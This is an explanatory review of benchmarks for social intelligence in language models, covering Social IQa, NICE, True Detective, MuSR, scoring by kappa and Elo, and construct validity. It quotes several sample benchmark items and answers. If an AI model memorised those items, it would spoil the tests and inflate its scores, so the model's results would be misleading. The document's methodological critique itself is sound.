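# Benchmarks of social intelligence in language models: question sets, mysteries and multi-agent games

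## Social intelligence and what a test score can show

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and act effectively with them. Psychologists have tried to measure it in humans for about a century. Computer scientists have recently begun to measure it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate more. People use these models for companionship, tutoring and customer service, where a clumsy reply can do harm.

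Researchers usually test social intelligence in language models with a benchmark, a set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring that they give to many models to compare them. These benchmarks vary widely. Some consist of short questions about everyday situations, and others of detective stories, staged conversations or party games in which players lie. It is far from obvious that a good score on one means the same thing as a good score on another.

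### One situation, four tests

Suppose six people are playing a game in which one is secretly a thief. Dana says she spent the first round guarding the vault. Tom remembers that during that round she asked him who was at the vault, so he suspects she is lying.

A researcher could turn this into a multiple-choice question. The model would read the facts and pick the most likely of four reasons for Dana's question. The researcher would see only that answer, which wouldn't show whether the model would have spotted the contradiction without being pointed to it, or known what to do next.

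A mystery story scatters the same facts over several pages, among other people's alibis and many irrelevant details, and the model has to name the thief at the end. This takes abductive reasoning, inferring the best explanation of the available evidence. The researcher observes the name and perhaps the model's stated reasons. But because the story is already over, the model never has to get information from Dana.

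In a role-played conversation, the model plays Tom. It has a private goal, such as finding out whether Dana is lying without losing her friendship, and talks to a person or another model playing Dana. SOTOPIA, a benchmark from 2024, works roughly like this. The transcript shows what Tom asked and how he reacted when Dana took offence. There is no correct transcript to compare it with, so somebody has to judge how well Tom did.

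Finally, the model can play a hidden-role game, such as Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side. The researcher observes statements, votes and the result. A win shows that the model's side did what the rules reward against those particular opponents. Luck may also have contributed, and a model can vote correctly against Dana for a bad reason.

These test formats differ in whether the model's responses affect what happens next and in how the model is scored. A test is static if nothing the model writes changes what comes next, and interactive if it runs over several turns and the model's actions affect what others do or what the model learns. The score can come from an answer key, the rules of a game or a judge. The judge may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's behaviour.

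| Format | Static or interactive | Usual source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice or ranking question | Static | Answer key |
| Mystery story followed by a question | Static | Answer key |
| Detective case in which the model gathers evidence | Interactive | Answer key |
| Role-played conversation | Interactive | Human or model judge |
| Hidden-role or bargaining game | Interactive | Rules |

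Scoring social questions with an answer key instead of a judge is less objective than it looks. It mostly moves the judging to an earlier stage, because somebody has to decide the correct answer, such as why a character asked about a vault. Interactive tests are harder to interpret. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-ended conversations mix many abilities in one scenario, so when a model fails, nobody can tell which ability was responsible. A question about one narrow ability is easier to interpret but less like real life.

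### What the term covers

In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) divided intelligence into mechanical intelligence for handling things, abstract intelligence for handling ideas and symbols, and social intelligence, the ability to understand and manage people, or "to act wisely in human relations". He remarked that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. He didn't use the term to mean anything especially kind-hearted, and he included confidence man, along with salesman and hotel clerk, among the jobs that would suit a successful politician.

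Thorndike's definition joins understanding people to acting on that understanding. Weis and Süß (2005) show in *Social Intelligence*, their review of the field, that most later psychologists kept only one half. Some defined social intelligence as judging feelings and motives correctly, others as getting along with people. A person can do the first well and the second badly. Tom may know that Dana is lying and still accuse her so crudely that the whole table takes her side. Similarly, on *SI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on real conversations from a social networking app, some leading models scored above a human expert on the quality of their reasoning process but below humans on the quality of their replies.

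Kihlstrom and Cantor (2019), in *Social Intelligence*, object to treating social intelligence as a kind of IQ. If it is an ability, it may be nothing more than general intelligence applied to people. They prefer to describe it as the knowledge a person brings to social life. Some of this knowledge is declarative, such as knowing that accused people tend to get defensive, and some is procedural, such as knowing how to phrase a question so that someone can back down without embarrassment. On this view, it makes more sense to ask what people know and how they use it to pursue their goals than to rank them on one scale.

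Theory of mind is narrower than social intelligence because it covers the understanding part but not the acting part. The term comes from work on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can see mental states directly and because attributing them helps to predict behaviour. Their examples include intention, knowledge, belief, doubt, pretending and liking. In the rest of this text, theory of mind means inferring what others believe, want, know, intend or feel.

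Benchmark builders define social intelligence differently. *SI-Bench* follows the psychologist Daniel Goleman in dividing it into social awareness and social facility, which roughly mean noticing and handling social situations. *SocialEval* (2025) starts from goals, and classes social situations as prosocial, proself or antisocial according to how people weigh their own interests against those of others. Qi and colleagues consulted experts and settled on four categories (cognition, interaction, experience and norms), which they split into 11 dimensions and 34 facets. They describe their test as the first "systematic and comprehensive" diagnostic benchmark of social intelligence. Some months later, *SocialArena* (2026) also described its own definition as the first systematic and comprehensive one. These differences support the assessment in a literature review, *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025),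 that the concept is "fragmented and inconsistently defined" in AI research.

Authors who share a definition of social intelligence may still test it differently. *PerSo* (2026) covers both the cognitive and the behavioural side of social intelligence in persuasion, but it tests the behavioural side by having a model pick out which of several written attempts changed somebody's mind. Recognising a persuasive message is surely related to writing one, but the task is still a static test of judgment.

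Researchers disagree more deeply about deception. A model that lies well in Werewolf is doing what Thorndike's confidence man does, and the rules reward it. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) discuss a related idea, emotional intelligence, in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*. They argue that someone who reads feelings to exploit people is less emotionally intelligent than someone who uses the same skill for mutual benefit, and they want unsafe responses to fail automatically. The same conduct could therefore earn a high score on one benchmark and a zero on another without either set of researchers having made a mistake.

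### Constructs and validity

Social intelligence is a construct, so nobody can observe it directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume shows up in test performance. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

Their worked example concerns a test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity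 brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, while its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible. This is the pattern we would expect if X measured anxiety rather than ambition.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) named the two kinds of evidence in that example. Convergent validity means that a test correlates with other tests of the same ability, preferably ones that use quite different methods. Discriminant validity means that it correlates less with tests of other abilities. Their "classic case" of a test that lacked discriminant validity was a test of social intelligence.

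The data came from a 1936 study of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test by R. L. Thorndike, Edward's son. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising the mental state behind a remark. If all three measured social intelligence, they should have correlated strongly with one another, but the correlations were only .30, .23 and .31. Sense of humour correlated more strongly with an ordinary comprehension test (.48), as did recognising mental states with vocabulary (.47). These results suggest that the social test largely measured verbal ability.

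Edward Thorndike thought convenient tests of social intelligence "hard to devise", because using the ability requires real people to respond to, time to adapt, and face, voice and gesture. Later research partly supports him. Weis and Süß describe studies in which raters scored people's behaviour in interviews. Two of these found social skill fairly distinct from academic intelligence, but a third, which used filmed scenes, found no coherent pattern. Tests of behaviour may therefore do better than written ones, but the human evidence doesn't guarantee it.

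Theory-of-mind tests have a similar history. In the Strange Stories task, people explain why a character said something that isn't literally true. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they choose a word for the mental state shown in a photograph of someone's eyes. In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) report that the average correlation between the two tests across 27 samples was 0.089, which is close to zero. The correlation alone can't show whether one of the tests is poor or "theory of mind" covers several abilities, a difficulty Cronbach and Meehl had warned about.

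Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that these worries carry over to language models. On this argument, people who rely on a mathematics benchmark want to know whether a model can do mathematics, and its score on those particular questions matters only as evidence of that. Language models add other problems. Their training data may contain test material (contamination), which lets them do well from memory. Larger models also tend to score higher on nearly everything, so two benchmarks can correlate across models without measuring the same specific ability.

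Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends that researchers write down, before building a test, how the construct should relate to other abilities and to particular tasks. These expected relations form the "nomological network" of his title. Specifying them guards against construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out relevant parts of what it is supposed to measure. A set of theory-of-mind questions labelled "social intelligence" would be a clear example. Freiesleben also notes that researchers can easily give the same model a great many tests, an advantage over human psychology. His approach requires them to work out how a model's behaviour on different tasks is related, but not whether the model really possesses a theory of mind.

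External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test, with other people, in other cultures or over a longer conversation. Parks and colleagues doubt that short written vignettes generalise well, because emotions unfold over time and people have to repair misunderstandings as they go. They add that a text-only test measures something closer to competence with emotional language than competence with emotions. That may be the competence that matters for a chatbot that only exchanges text, but it would not be for a robot in a care home.

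### Agreement between raters

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Campbell and Fiske place it on a continuum with validity, where reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between two very different ones. A benchmark is unreliable if rewording its questions changes the models' ranking, or if a second judge would give different marks. Reliability is necessary because a score that is mostly noise cannot measure anything, but it is not sufficient. For example, two judges who both favour long replies will agree about which model has better manners, even though both may be wrong.

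Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same judgment. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two raters read 100 statements from a game and mark each as a lie or as honest. Both say "lie" for 10 statements and "honest" for 70, and they differ on the remaining 20, so they agree 80% of the time. But each of them says "honest" for 80 statements in all, and two people who did that at random would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

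kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.2 × 0.2 for "lie" plus 0.8 × 0.8 for "honest", or 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), about 0.38. A third rater who marks every statement as honest without reading it would also agree with the first rater 80% of the time, but chance agreement would also be 0.80, so kappa would be zero.

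These figures follow an example in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes on statistics, which also gives a common rule of thumb for kappa. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good, and anything higher very good. The bands are only a guide, since kappa depends on how common each category is. If two raters are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, their kappa is 0.64 when half the statements are lies but 0.39 when only a tenth are. For marks on a scale, a weighted version of kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

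### Ratings from games

Games need no raters of this sort, but they do need some way of turning wins and losses into a measure of strength. Most researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With a 200-point lead for A, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so A should win roughly 76% of the time. The conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure for leads of 198 to 206 points. (In chess it is strictly an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win.)

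The Elo formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. A rating of 1,600 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing who else was playing. This matters more in social games than in chess, because the other players shape how a conversation unfolds. *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of 22 games for language models, addresses this by having every model play every role against the other models in a balanced schedule. It estimates ratings on the Elo scale from the results of the 18 competitive games. One model will come top even if all of them are easy to fool, so researchers need to include human players to find out how it would do against people.

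## Multiple-choice and ranking questions about everyday situations

The simplest social test describes a small situation and follows it with a question. Researchers can collect thousands of these questions and score the answers instantly. *SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), the first large benchmark of social common sense, contains 37,588 of them.

### How Social IQa works

Each item has a context of about 14 words, a question about somebody in it and three possible answers. In one item, Alex has spilled freshly prepared food all over the floor, and the model must choose whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. Hardly anyone needs to think about this, but Sap and colleagues expected such questions to be harder for models, because models learn from written text and people seldom write down what everyone knows.

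They started from ATOMIC, a database of about 24,000 short event descriptions with placeholders for the people, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". ATOMIC records nine kinds of inference about an event. Six concern the person who acts: their motives, what they had to do beforehand, what they are like, how they feel afterwards, what they want next and what happens to them. The other three cover how everyone else involved feels, what they want and what happens to them.

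Crowd workers turned each event into a sentence with names in it. Other workers expanded the sentence into a context, adapted a question based on one of the nine kinds of inference, and wrote two correct answers.

Good wrong answers are harder to get. People who write something false on purpose tend to leave signs such as negations or a gloomier tone, and a model can learn to spot these without understanding the situation. Sap and colleagues therefore collected wrong answers in two ways. They asked the workers for two subtly wrong answers that resembled the right ones in topic, length and style. They also showed workers the same context with a different question, asked for two *right* answers to it, and used those as wrong answers to the original question. In Alex's case, the different question asked what Alex needed to do before the spill, and the workers answered that Alex needed to have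 slippery hands and to get ready to eat.

Both are sensible things to say about Alex, but wrong as answers to what Alex will want to do next. Their writers were trying to be correct, so their tone doesn't mark them as wrong. They also fit the topic, so a model gains little by picking the answer most related to food and floors. To reject them, it has to keep track of what happens before and after the spill. Sap and colleagues checked the tone by comparing the average pleasantness, intensity and dominance of the words. The switched answers differed from the correct ones by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, much less than the handwritten wrong answers did on pleasantness and dominance.

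Each final question has one correct answer and the two wrong answers that follow least from it. Three more workers then answered each question, and another five answered each one in the development and test sets, which are held out for evaluation. The majority vote became the answer key, and questions without a majority were dropped. The workers' kappa was .70, which means that two workers picked the same answer about 80% of the time if the right answer appears equally often in each of the three positions. Finally, adversarial filtering used a classifier trained on style to remove the easier questions from the development and test sets.

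### Early scores

New workers who answered 900 questions from each evaluation set scored 87% on the development set and 84% on the test set. BERT-large, the best of the three models that Sap and colleagues tested, scored 64.5% on the test set after extra training on more than 33,000 Social IQa questions, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Sap and colleagues removed parts of the input to see where BERT-large's score came from. On the development set, the model scored 66.0% with the full input, 52.7% without the context, 52.1% without the question and 45.5% with neither. If the wrong answers give no sign of being wrong, a model that sees only the three answers should do no better than chance, or 33.3%. BERT-large scored 12 points above that, which is more than a third of its advantage over chance with the full input.

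Some of those 12 points probably come from leftover stylistic clues. Others may come from real but shallow knowledge, such as the fact that few people want to run around in a mess, whatever the context. Either way, part of a Social IQa score doesn't depend on reading the situation.

BERT-large's mistakes also suggest that it relied on word associations. In one item, Aubrey is older and stronger than Alex but loses to Alex at arm wrestling. The model chose "ashamed" for how Alex would feel, which fits Aubrey. In another, a guest is checking in with a hotel concierge, and the model predicted that she would next want to arrive at a hotel.

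The same confusion turned up three years later in a much larger model. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, gave GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, up to 35 solved examples before each question, but its accuracy reached only 55%. It scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main character than on questions about other people. For example, told that Aubrey babysat Tracy's children to earn extra money, GPT-3 predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a vacation.

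The 2022 paper also included stories in which somebody moves an object, sometimes while another character is out of the room. GPT-3 correctly answered 90 to 100% of the factual questions about where the object was. On questions about where a character would look for it, which had two possible answers, its best score was 60%. Sap and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was probably not the most effective way to give them social understanding.

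Scores on Social IQa rose quickly. The 2019 paper had estimated that BERT-large would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80%. By 2021, other researchers had reached 83% by training a newer model on Social IQa's training set. In 2022, Google's PaLM reached 73% without that training.

### A contested answer key

The accuracy of the answer key matters more once models approach human scores. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) drew 125 questions at random from Social IQa's development set. They showed people each answer without the alternatives and asked how plausible it was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each answer received five ratings. For 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%), the answer with the highest average rating was not the one in the key.

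One of these questions asks how Ash will feel after failing a test, retaking it and doing better. Raters gave "proud" an average of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the answer marked correct.

Other questions are broken. In one, Skylar isn't sure whether the stove is off and goes back to check. The question is what Skylar needs to do before this, and the options are "anxious", "needed to have turned on the toaster" and "good". Two of these would answer a question about feelings, so they may well be misplaced switched answers. When Palta and colleagues went through the 28 questions by hand, they mostly found ambiguity or answers that didn't fit the question. Most of the uncontested questions they examined had no obvious fault.

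The 22.4% shouldn't be read as the share of wrong keys. An average of five ratings is noisy, and the raters agreed only moderately (an alpha of 0.46, on a scale similar to kappa). Because the sample had only 125 questions, the figure for the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 30%. All the raters lived in the United States. They also judged each answer alone, whereas people choosing among three answers can use the alternatives to work out what the question writer had in mind. When Palta and colleagues showed new raters the complete questions, the majority choice matched the key 89.1% of the time.

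Still, these results show that improvements beyond roughly 90% on Social IQa mean very little. A model that always chose the answer people rated most plausible would score only 77.6% on this sample, and one that always chose the majority answer of people who saw all three options would score about 89%. To reach 95%, a model would have to choose the key's answer over the majority's on at least half of the disputed questions. Better social judgment would not achieve this, but the model might do it by learning the habits of the workers who wrote the benchmark or by having seen the answers in its training data.

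Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, do without a single key. They asked 100 people to complete each of 101 descriptions of everyday events, for example with the purpose of an action. They grouped answers that expressed the same idea and compared the spread of human answers, P, with the spread of a model's answers, Q, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

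Suppose 60% of people say that someone is boiling water to cook, 30% say to make tea and 10% say to kill germs. A model that gives these answers in the same proportions gets a divergence of 0, the best possible score. A model that says cooking 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly gets about 0.36, even though its most common answer matches people's. Cheng and colleagues found that people did far better than strong models on this measure. Their questions are more about tools, times and purposes than relationships, but the method would work well for questions like the one about Ash's feelings. However, it requires 100 answers per question.

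### Whether Social IQa still separates models

A benchmark can't distinguish between models whose scores differ only by chance. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were highly saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was modest, and expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Both patterns suggest that Social IQa is more likely to be saturated, since it is seven years old and was written by crowd workers.

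The scores that Palta and colleagues collected in 2024 suggest that it had already reached this point. GPT-4 matched the answer key on 81.7% of questions. Yi 34B, a freely available model, and Yi 9B, a version about a quarter of its size, both matched it on 87.0%. The human majority was only two points ahead of the Yi models. In a sample this small, a difference between two models is convincing only if it is about nine points or more. With the full development set, a little over two points would be enough, but the contested questions leave little room for higher scores.

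The test could still separate these models from weak ones, such as the smallest LLaMA 2, which scored 64.3%. But it is a poor way to rank leading models, and current ones are far stronger than those of 2024. Researchers seem to treat questions this old as routine. For example, *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) took its "standard" tasks from BIG-Bench, an older collection that includes Social IQa, and its "hard" tasks from newer benchmarks such as ToMBench.

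Models also score highly on newer questions with one right answer. *ZenGen* (2026) introduced SoMBench, which has 3,481 questions about 284 social scenarios, with several question formats for each scenario. Across 20 models, average accuracy was 94.5% on questions with one correct option, 55.6% when the model had to select every option that applied, and 62.9% on open-ended questions, which two model judges scored.

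The report attributes the drop on select-all questions to models noticing one social cue and missing the rest. All-or-nothing scoring could also produce much of the drop, even if models judge individual options fairly well. A model that judges each of four options correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole set right only 55% of the time. The stricter format can still reveal differences between models that the easier one hides.

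### Ranking responses from best to worst

NICE, the benchmark by Qi and colleagues mentioned earlier, makes closed questions harder by having the model rank three responses to a situation, from the best to one that ignores important information or oversteps a boundary. The model scores only if its whole order matches the experts' ranking, so a random guess succeeds one time in six. All 137 items are in Chinese and set in Chinese contexts. The developers adapted 88 of them from existing tests and wrote 49 from scratch, each for one of the framework's 34 facets.

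In one item about a first meeting, all the models and human participants identified the best response, but they disagreed about where to rank a 180-degree bow. Ten of the 14 participants ranked it last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, and GPT-5.5's explanation described the bow as a sign of politeness. An ordinary multiple-choice question would not have revealed this difference, because everyone would have answered it correctly.

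Qi and colleagues put unusual effort into validation. They interviewed ten experts and had 16 rate the draft framework for necessity, relevance and distinctness. Five then discussed the disputed parts, and nine compared the importance of the components. Twelve evaluators who had not written any items then scored each item out of 5 for clarity, neutrality and whether it tested the intended ability. Any item that scored below 3.5 on any criterion went back for revision.

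This is far more scrutiny than the Social IQa questions received. But the developers revised weak items until they passed, and in the last round they returned the items to the same experts who had marked them down, so the final ratings were bound to look good. Those experts came to accept the items, which is weaker evidence than a fresh panel's approval would have been.

### Do models outscore people on NICE?

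Qi and colleagues tested five leading models of April 2026 and 14 university-educated adults who were native speakers of Chinese. The models averaged 75.1% and the people 70.4%, a difference of about six questions out of 137.

| Dimension | Items | Models (%) | People (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 12 | 90.0 | 72.6 | +17.4 |
| Self-consistency | 12 | 72.2 | 58.3 | +13.9 |
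| Emotional utilisation | 12 | 95.6 | 82.7 | +12.9 |
| Social perception | 12 | 78.9 | 66.7 | +12.2 |
| Adaptive learning | 12 | 78.9 | 68.5 | +10.4 |
| Observational imitation | 12 | 63.9 | 60.7 | +3.2 |
| Relationship management | 13 | 85.1 | 84.6 | +0.5 |
| Social understanding | 12 | 80.6 | 81.5 | −0.9 |
| Moral and ethical intelligence | 16 | 71.7 | 73.2 | −1.5 |
| Sociocultural intelligence | 12 | 67.2 | 71.4 | −4.2 |
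| Communication | 12 | 42.8 | 51.8 | −9.0 |

Qi and colleagues report a highly significant difference (t = 3.80, p < .001), but this overstates the evidence because they count five models run three times each as 15 models. The repeat runs add little information because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time. Recalculating from the published averages with five models gives a t of about 2.6 and a p-value of about .03.

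A larger uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Qi and colleagues estimated how much scores would vary with a different sample of questions. The range for people was 66.0% to 74.6%. For GPT-5.5, one of the two best models, it was 72.0% to 84.9%, and for Claude Opus 4.7, the weakest, it was 63.5% to 78.3%. Another set of 137 questions could easily have produced a smaller gap between models and people, or perhaps none, though overlapping ranges don't prove that the two are equally good.

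Two of the dimensions in NICE also favour the models. Social responsibility includes explaining one's reasoning so that humans can understand an AI system's decisions, as well as protecting confidential information. Self-consistency includes keeping a stable personality as a single model. These definitions were written with AI systems in mind, and developers may well train models to behave this way. The two dimensions cover 24 of the 137 items but account for more than half of the models' lead. On the remaining 113 items, the lead is about 2.5 points.

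A NICE score measures agreement with experts, so a participant who ranks two responses differently from the experts may have poor social judgment or may just see the situation differently. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about psychology and etiquette, and they may be better than ordinary people at predicting what an expert would approve of. That is not obviously the same skill as getting along with people. An independent panel of socially successful people, ranking the same responses without seeing the experts' rankings, would help to distinguish the two skills.

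The results suggest that leading models agree with these experts about as often as a small group of educated Chinese adults do, and possibly somewhat more. They don't show how people in general, or people in other cultures, would compare. Qi and colleagues caution that some of the norms may not apply in other cultures.

Communication was the weakest dimension for people and for models on average, and the only one where people had a clear lead. That lead may be small, since the estimated range for the difference is 0.8 to 17.0 points. Qi and colleagues attribute the models' weakness mainly to conversations over several turns. But the 12 communication items cover six facets, or about two each, and scores on the multi-turn items varied widely, from all correct for Claude Opus 4.7 to none for Qwen3.6 Plus.

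A model that failed a communication item usually failed it in all three runs, which Qi and colleagues cite as evidence of a systematic weakness. However, the models were set to give their most likely answer, so we would expect them to repeat a failure whatever its cause.

The items may also contribute to the problem. Evaluators gave communication the lowest average rating of the 11 dimensions for clear wording and a stable ranking, 4.0 out of 5. As with Social IQa, people may do badly on these questions because the answer key is debatable. Having several hundred people rank the responses to a larger set of communication items would show whether this is the case.

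### What a single question leaves out

Each of these questions ends when the model answers, so it doesn't show how the other person would have reacted. Parks and colleagues list several abilities that show only over multiple turns, including repairing misunderstandings, maintaining rapport and responding to escalation. A model could rank three apologies perfectly and still repeat the offence two messages later. NICE has a facet for multi-turn communication, but even there the model only ranks three prepared responses.

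Because the options are supplied, the model also only has to recognise a tactful reply rather than write one. The gap between *SI-Bench*'s marks for reasoning and for final replies suggests that this difference matters. So does the range of scores on *ZenGen*'s open-ended questions, from 34% to 82% across models, although part of that spread may come from the model judges.

A short context also contains few details beyond the relevant ones, so a model has little to sort through. The item in which Alex spills the food mentions the food, the floor and the mess, and little else. In real life Alex might also have a guest at the door, a dog in the kitchen and a partner who cooked the same meal yesterday, and part of social intelligence is working out which of these matters.

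## Mystery stories followed by a question

Detective stories make the reader separate clues from irrelevant details. In the simplest tests based on these stories, the model receives the whole story at once and has to say who did it.

### True Detective

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) contains 191 puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where professional and aspiring writers publish short cases. The puzzles average about 1,200 words. In nearly all of them, the reader picks the guilty person from four or five options, and random guessing gets 24% right. About 2,000 visitors had tried each puzzle, so the human figures are unusually reliable. Visitors chose the right answer on their first attempt 47% of the time on average, and the ten best solvers on the site got 80 to 90% right.

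GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scored 27% when it had to answer immediately, which is no better than guessing. It scored 38% when it reasoned step by step first. The margin of error with 191 puzzles is about seven points, so the second score is better than chance but worse than the average visitor's. GPT-4 also tended to fail on the puzzles that people found hard.

Each puzzle comes with its author's explanation of the solution. When Del and Fishel added the explanation to the prompt, GPT-4's score rose to 83%, so most of its earlier errors came from failing to work out the explanation itself. GPT-3.5, an older model, reached only 63% even with the explanation, so it had trouble both working out an explanation and choosing the option that matched one it was given.

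The 83% is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because an explanation can give the answer away. In the puzzle that Del and Fishel print in full, one of five children at an Easter egg hunt has found a golden egg behind an old oak, and the puzzle author's explanation names the child.

That puzzle, which 61% of visitors solved, also needs very little insight into children, because a reader could solve it by marking the five children's positions on a map. Cole spent the hunt in the shrubbery, Rachel at the rock pile and Justin in the sand pit. Anna was upset about finding so few eggs and stayed close to one of the mothers. Somebody had to warn Lizzie about dead branches on the oak, so Lizzie has the egg.

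### How MuSR builds a mystery

Human authors are slow and don't label the steps of their reasoning. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MuSR*, used GPT-4 to write 250 murder mysteries from a plan that fixes the solution in advance. (The benchmark also has two other kinds of story, about misplaced objects and about assigning people to jobs.)

To start the plan, a program creates two suspects and picks one at random as the murderer. It gives the murderer three "gold facts": a means (access to the weapon), a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of the three, chosen at random, plus a suspicious fact that has no bearing on the crime. In one published case, the victim is Mack, a young man killed with nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site. Mackenzie, the murderer, has all three gold facts. Ana, who is innocent, has a motive and an opportunity, and her suspicious fact is that she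 cleans her car obsessively.

GPT-4 then expands each gold fact into a reasoning tree. It supports each statement with two facts that will appear in the story and one piece of common sense that won't. For example, Mackenzie has a means because he owns nunchaku and knows how to use them. Two facts in the story support his ownership: somebody saw him buying a pair, and the detective found a pair in his house. The reader has to supply the common sense that people generally own what they have bought and keep at home.

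Programs called validators check each branch, mostly by searching for forbidden words. For example, "motive" is forbidden in the lower levels of a tree because the reader is supposed to work out the motive. If GPT-4's output fails the check three times, the program stops expanding that branch.

Finally, GPT-4 writes the story in chapters. The program gives it the facts about one suspect at a time, because it tended to summarise when it got everything at once, and then joins the chapters. In a trial with 25 mysteries, adding chapters and validators raised the average story length from about 430 words to 900, and the share of planned facts included from two thirds to 95%.

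### A small case with two suspects

Suppose Leon conducts an amateur orchestra. During the interval of a concert, somebody puts a horse sedative in his tea, and he dies. A MuSR-style plan might look like this:

| | Nora, violinist | Felix, cellist |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Works at a stable that stocks the sedative | Is married to a vet who keeps it at home |
| Opportunity | Carried the tea to Leon's dressing room | None: spent the interval on stage, replacing a string in front of the audience |
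| Motive | Leon gave away the solo she had practised for months; she told everyone she was delighted, and has avoided him since | Leon caught him stealing from the orchestra and gave him until Monday to confess |
| Suspicious fact | None | Deleted all his messages that night |

Nora has all three gold facts, so she is the murderer. The reader has to infer her motive socially. She says she is delighted, and the reader has to notice that her behaviour doesn't match her words and recognise why a public disappointment might hurt. Felix's motive is easier to see, since Leon's ultimatum is explicit, but the reader still has to understand how exposure would harm him. For means and opportunity, the reader mostly has to keep track of objects and places.

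However, a reader can solve the case without thinking about anyone's feelings. Felix was on stage and couldn't have reached the tea, so Nora is the only suspect left.

We can estimate how often this shortcut works. The innocent suspect lacks one of the three gold facts at random, so the motive should be the missing one in about a third of cases. Imagine a solver that judges means and opportunity perfectly and ignores motives. It solves the other two-thirds of cases and guesses between two suspects in the rest:

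2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, or about 83%

A solver that judged only motives, also perfectly, would get 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%. These figures are idealised, because real MuSR stories are messier and opportunity can also depend on relationships, such as why the victim trusted somebody with a key. But a solver could still score high without understanding motives.

*ABACUS* (2026), a paper on letting a program combine a model's separate judgments, describes a MuSR case whose answer depends on motive. Somebody has poisoned Murray with bleach, and both suspects had access to it. One suspect is Gloria, whose choreography Murray had leaked to a rival troupe. The other is Chris, a coach whose chapter mentions a report from three years earlier of a player accidentally swallowing cleaning fluid.

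Kimi, a Chinese model, chose Chris. Its mistake was a social one, since it read a possible blackmail motive into the old report although the story mentions no threat from Murray. The *ABACUS* program scored each suspect separately on means, opportunity and motive, with up to one point for each. Gloria got 2.37 points and Chris 1.55, and motive accounted for 82% of the difference.

### How people and models do on MuSR

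Seven people, four of whom had worked on the paper, tested whether the mysteries could be solved. Each of the 34 cases went to three of them. Their answers were right 92.1% of the time on average, and the majority answer was right in 32 cases. The group was small and unusual, although the best reader across all three kinds of story was a student who didn't know how the benchmark was made.

Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made almost no difference to its score, but explaining that the murderer must have means, motive and opportunity raised it by about 15 points.

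| Solver | Prompt | True Detective | MuSR murders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | Plain question | 27% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 38% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 | Reasoning, with the rule explained | | 80.4% |
| GPT-4 | The same, with a solved example | | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | Answer with a number only | 39.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Answer with a number only | 42.9% | 60.8% |
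| People (average) | MuSR participants had the rule | 47% | 92.1% |

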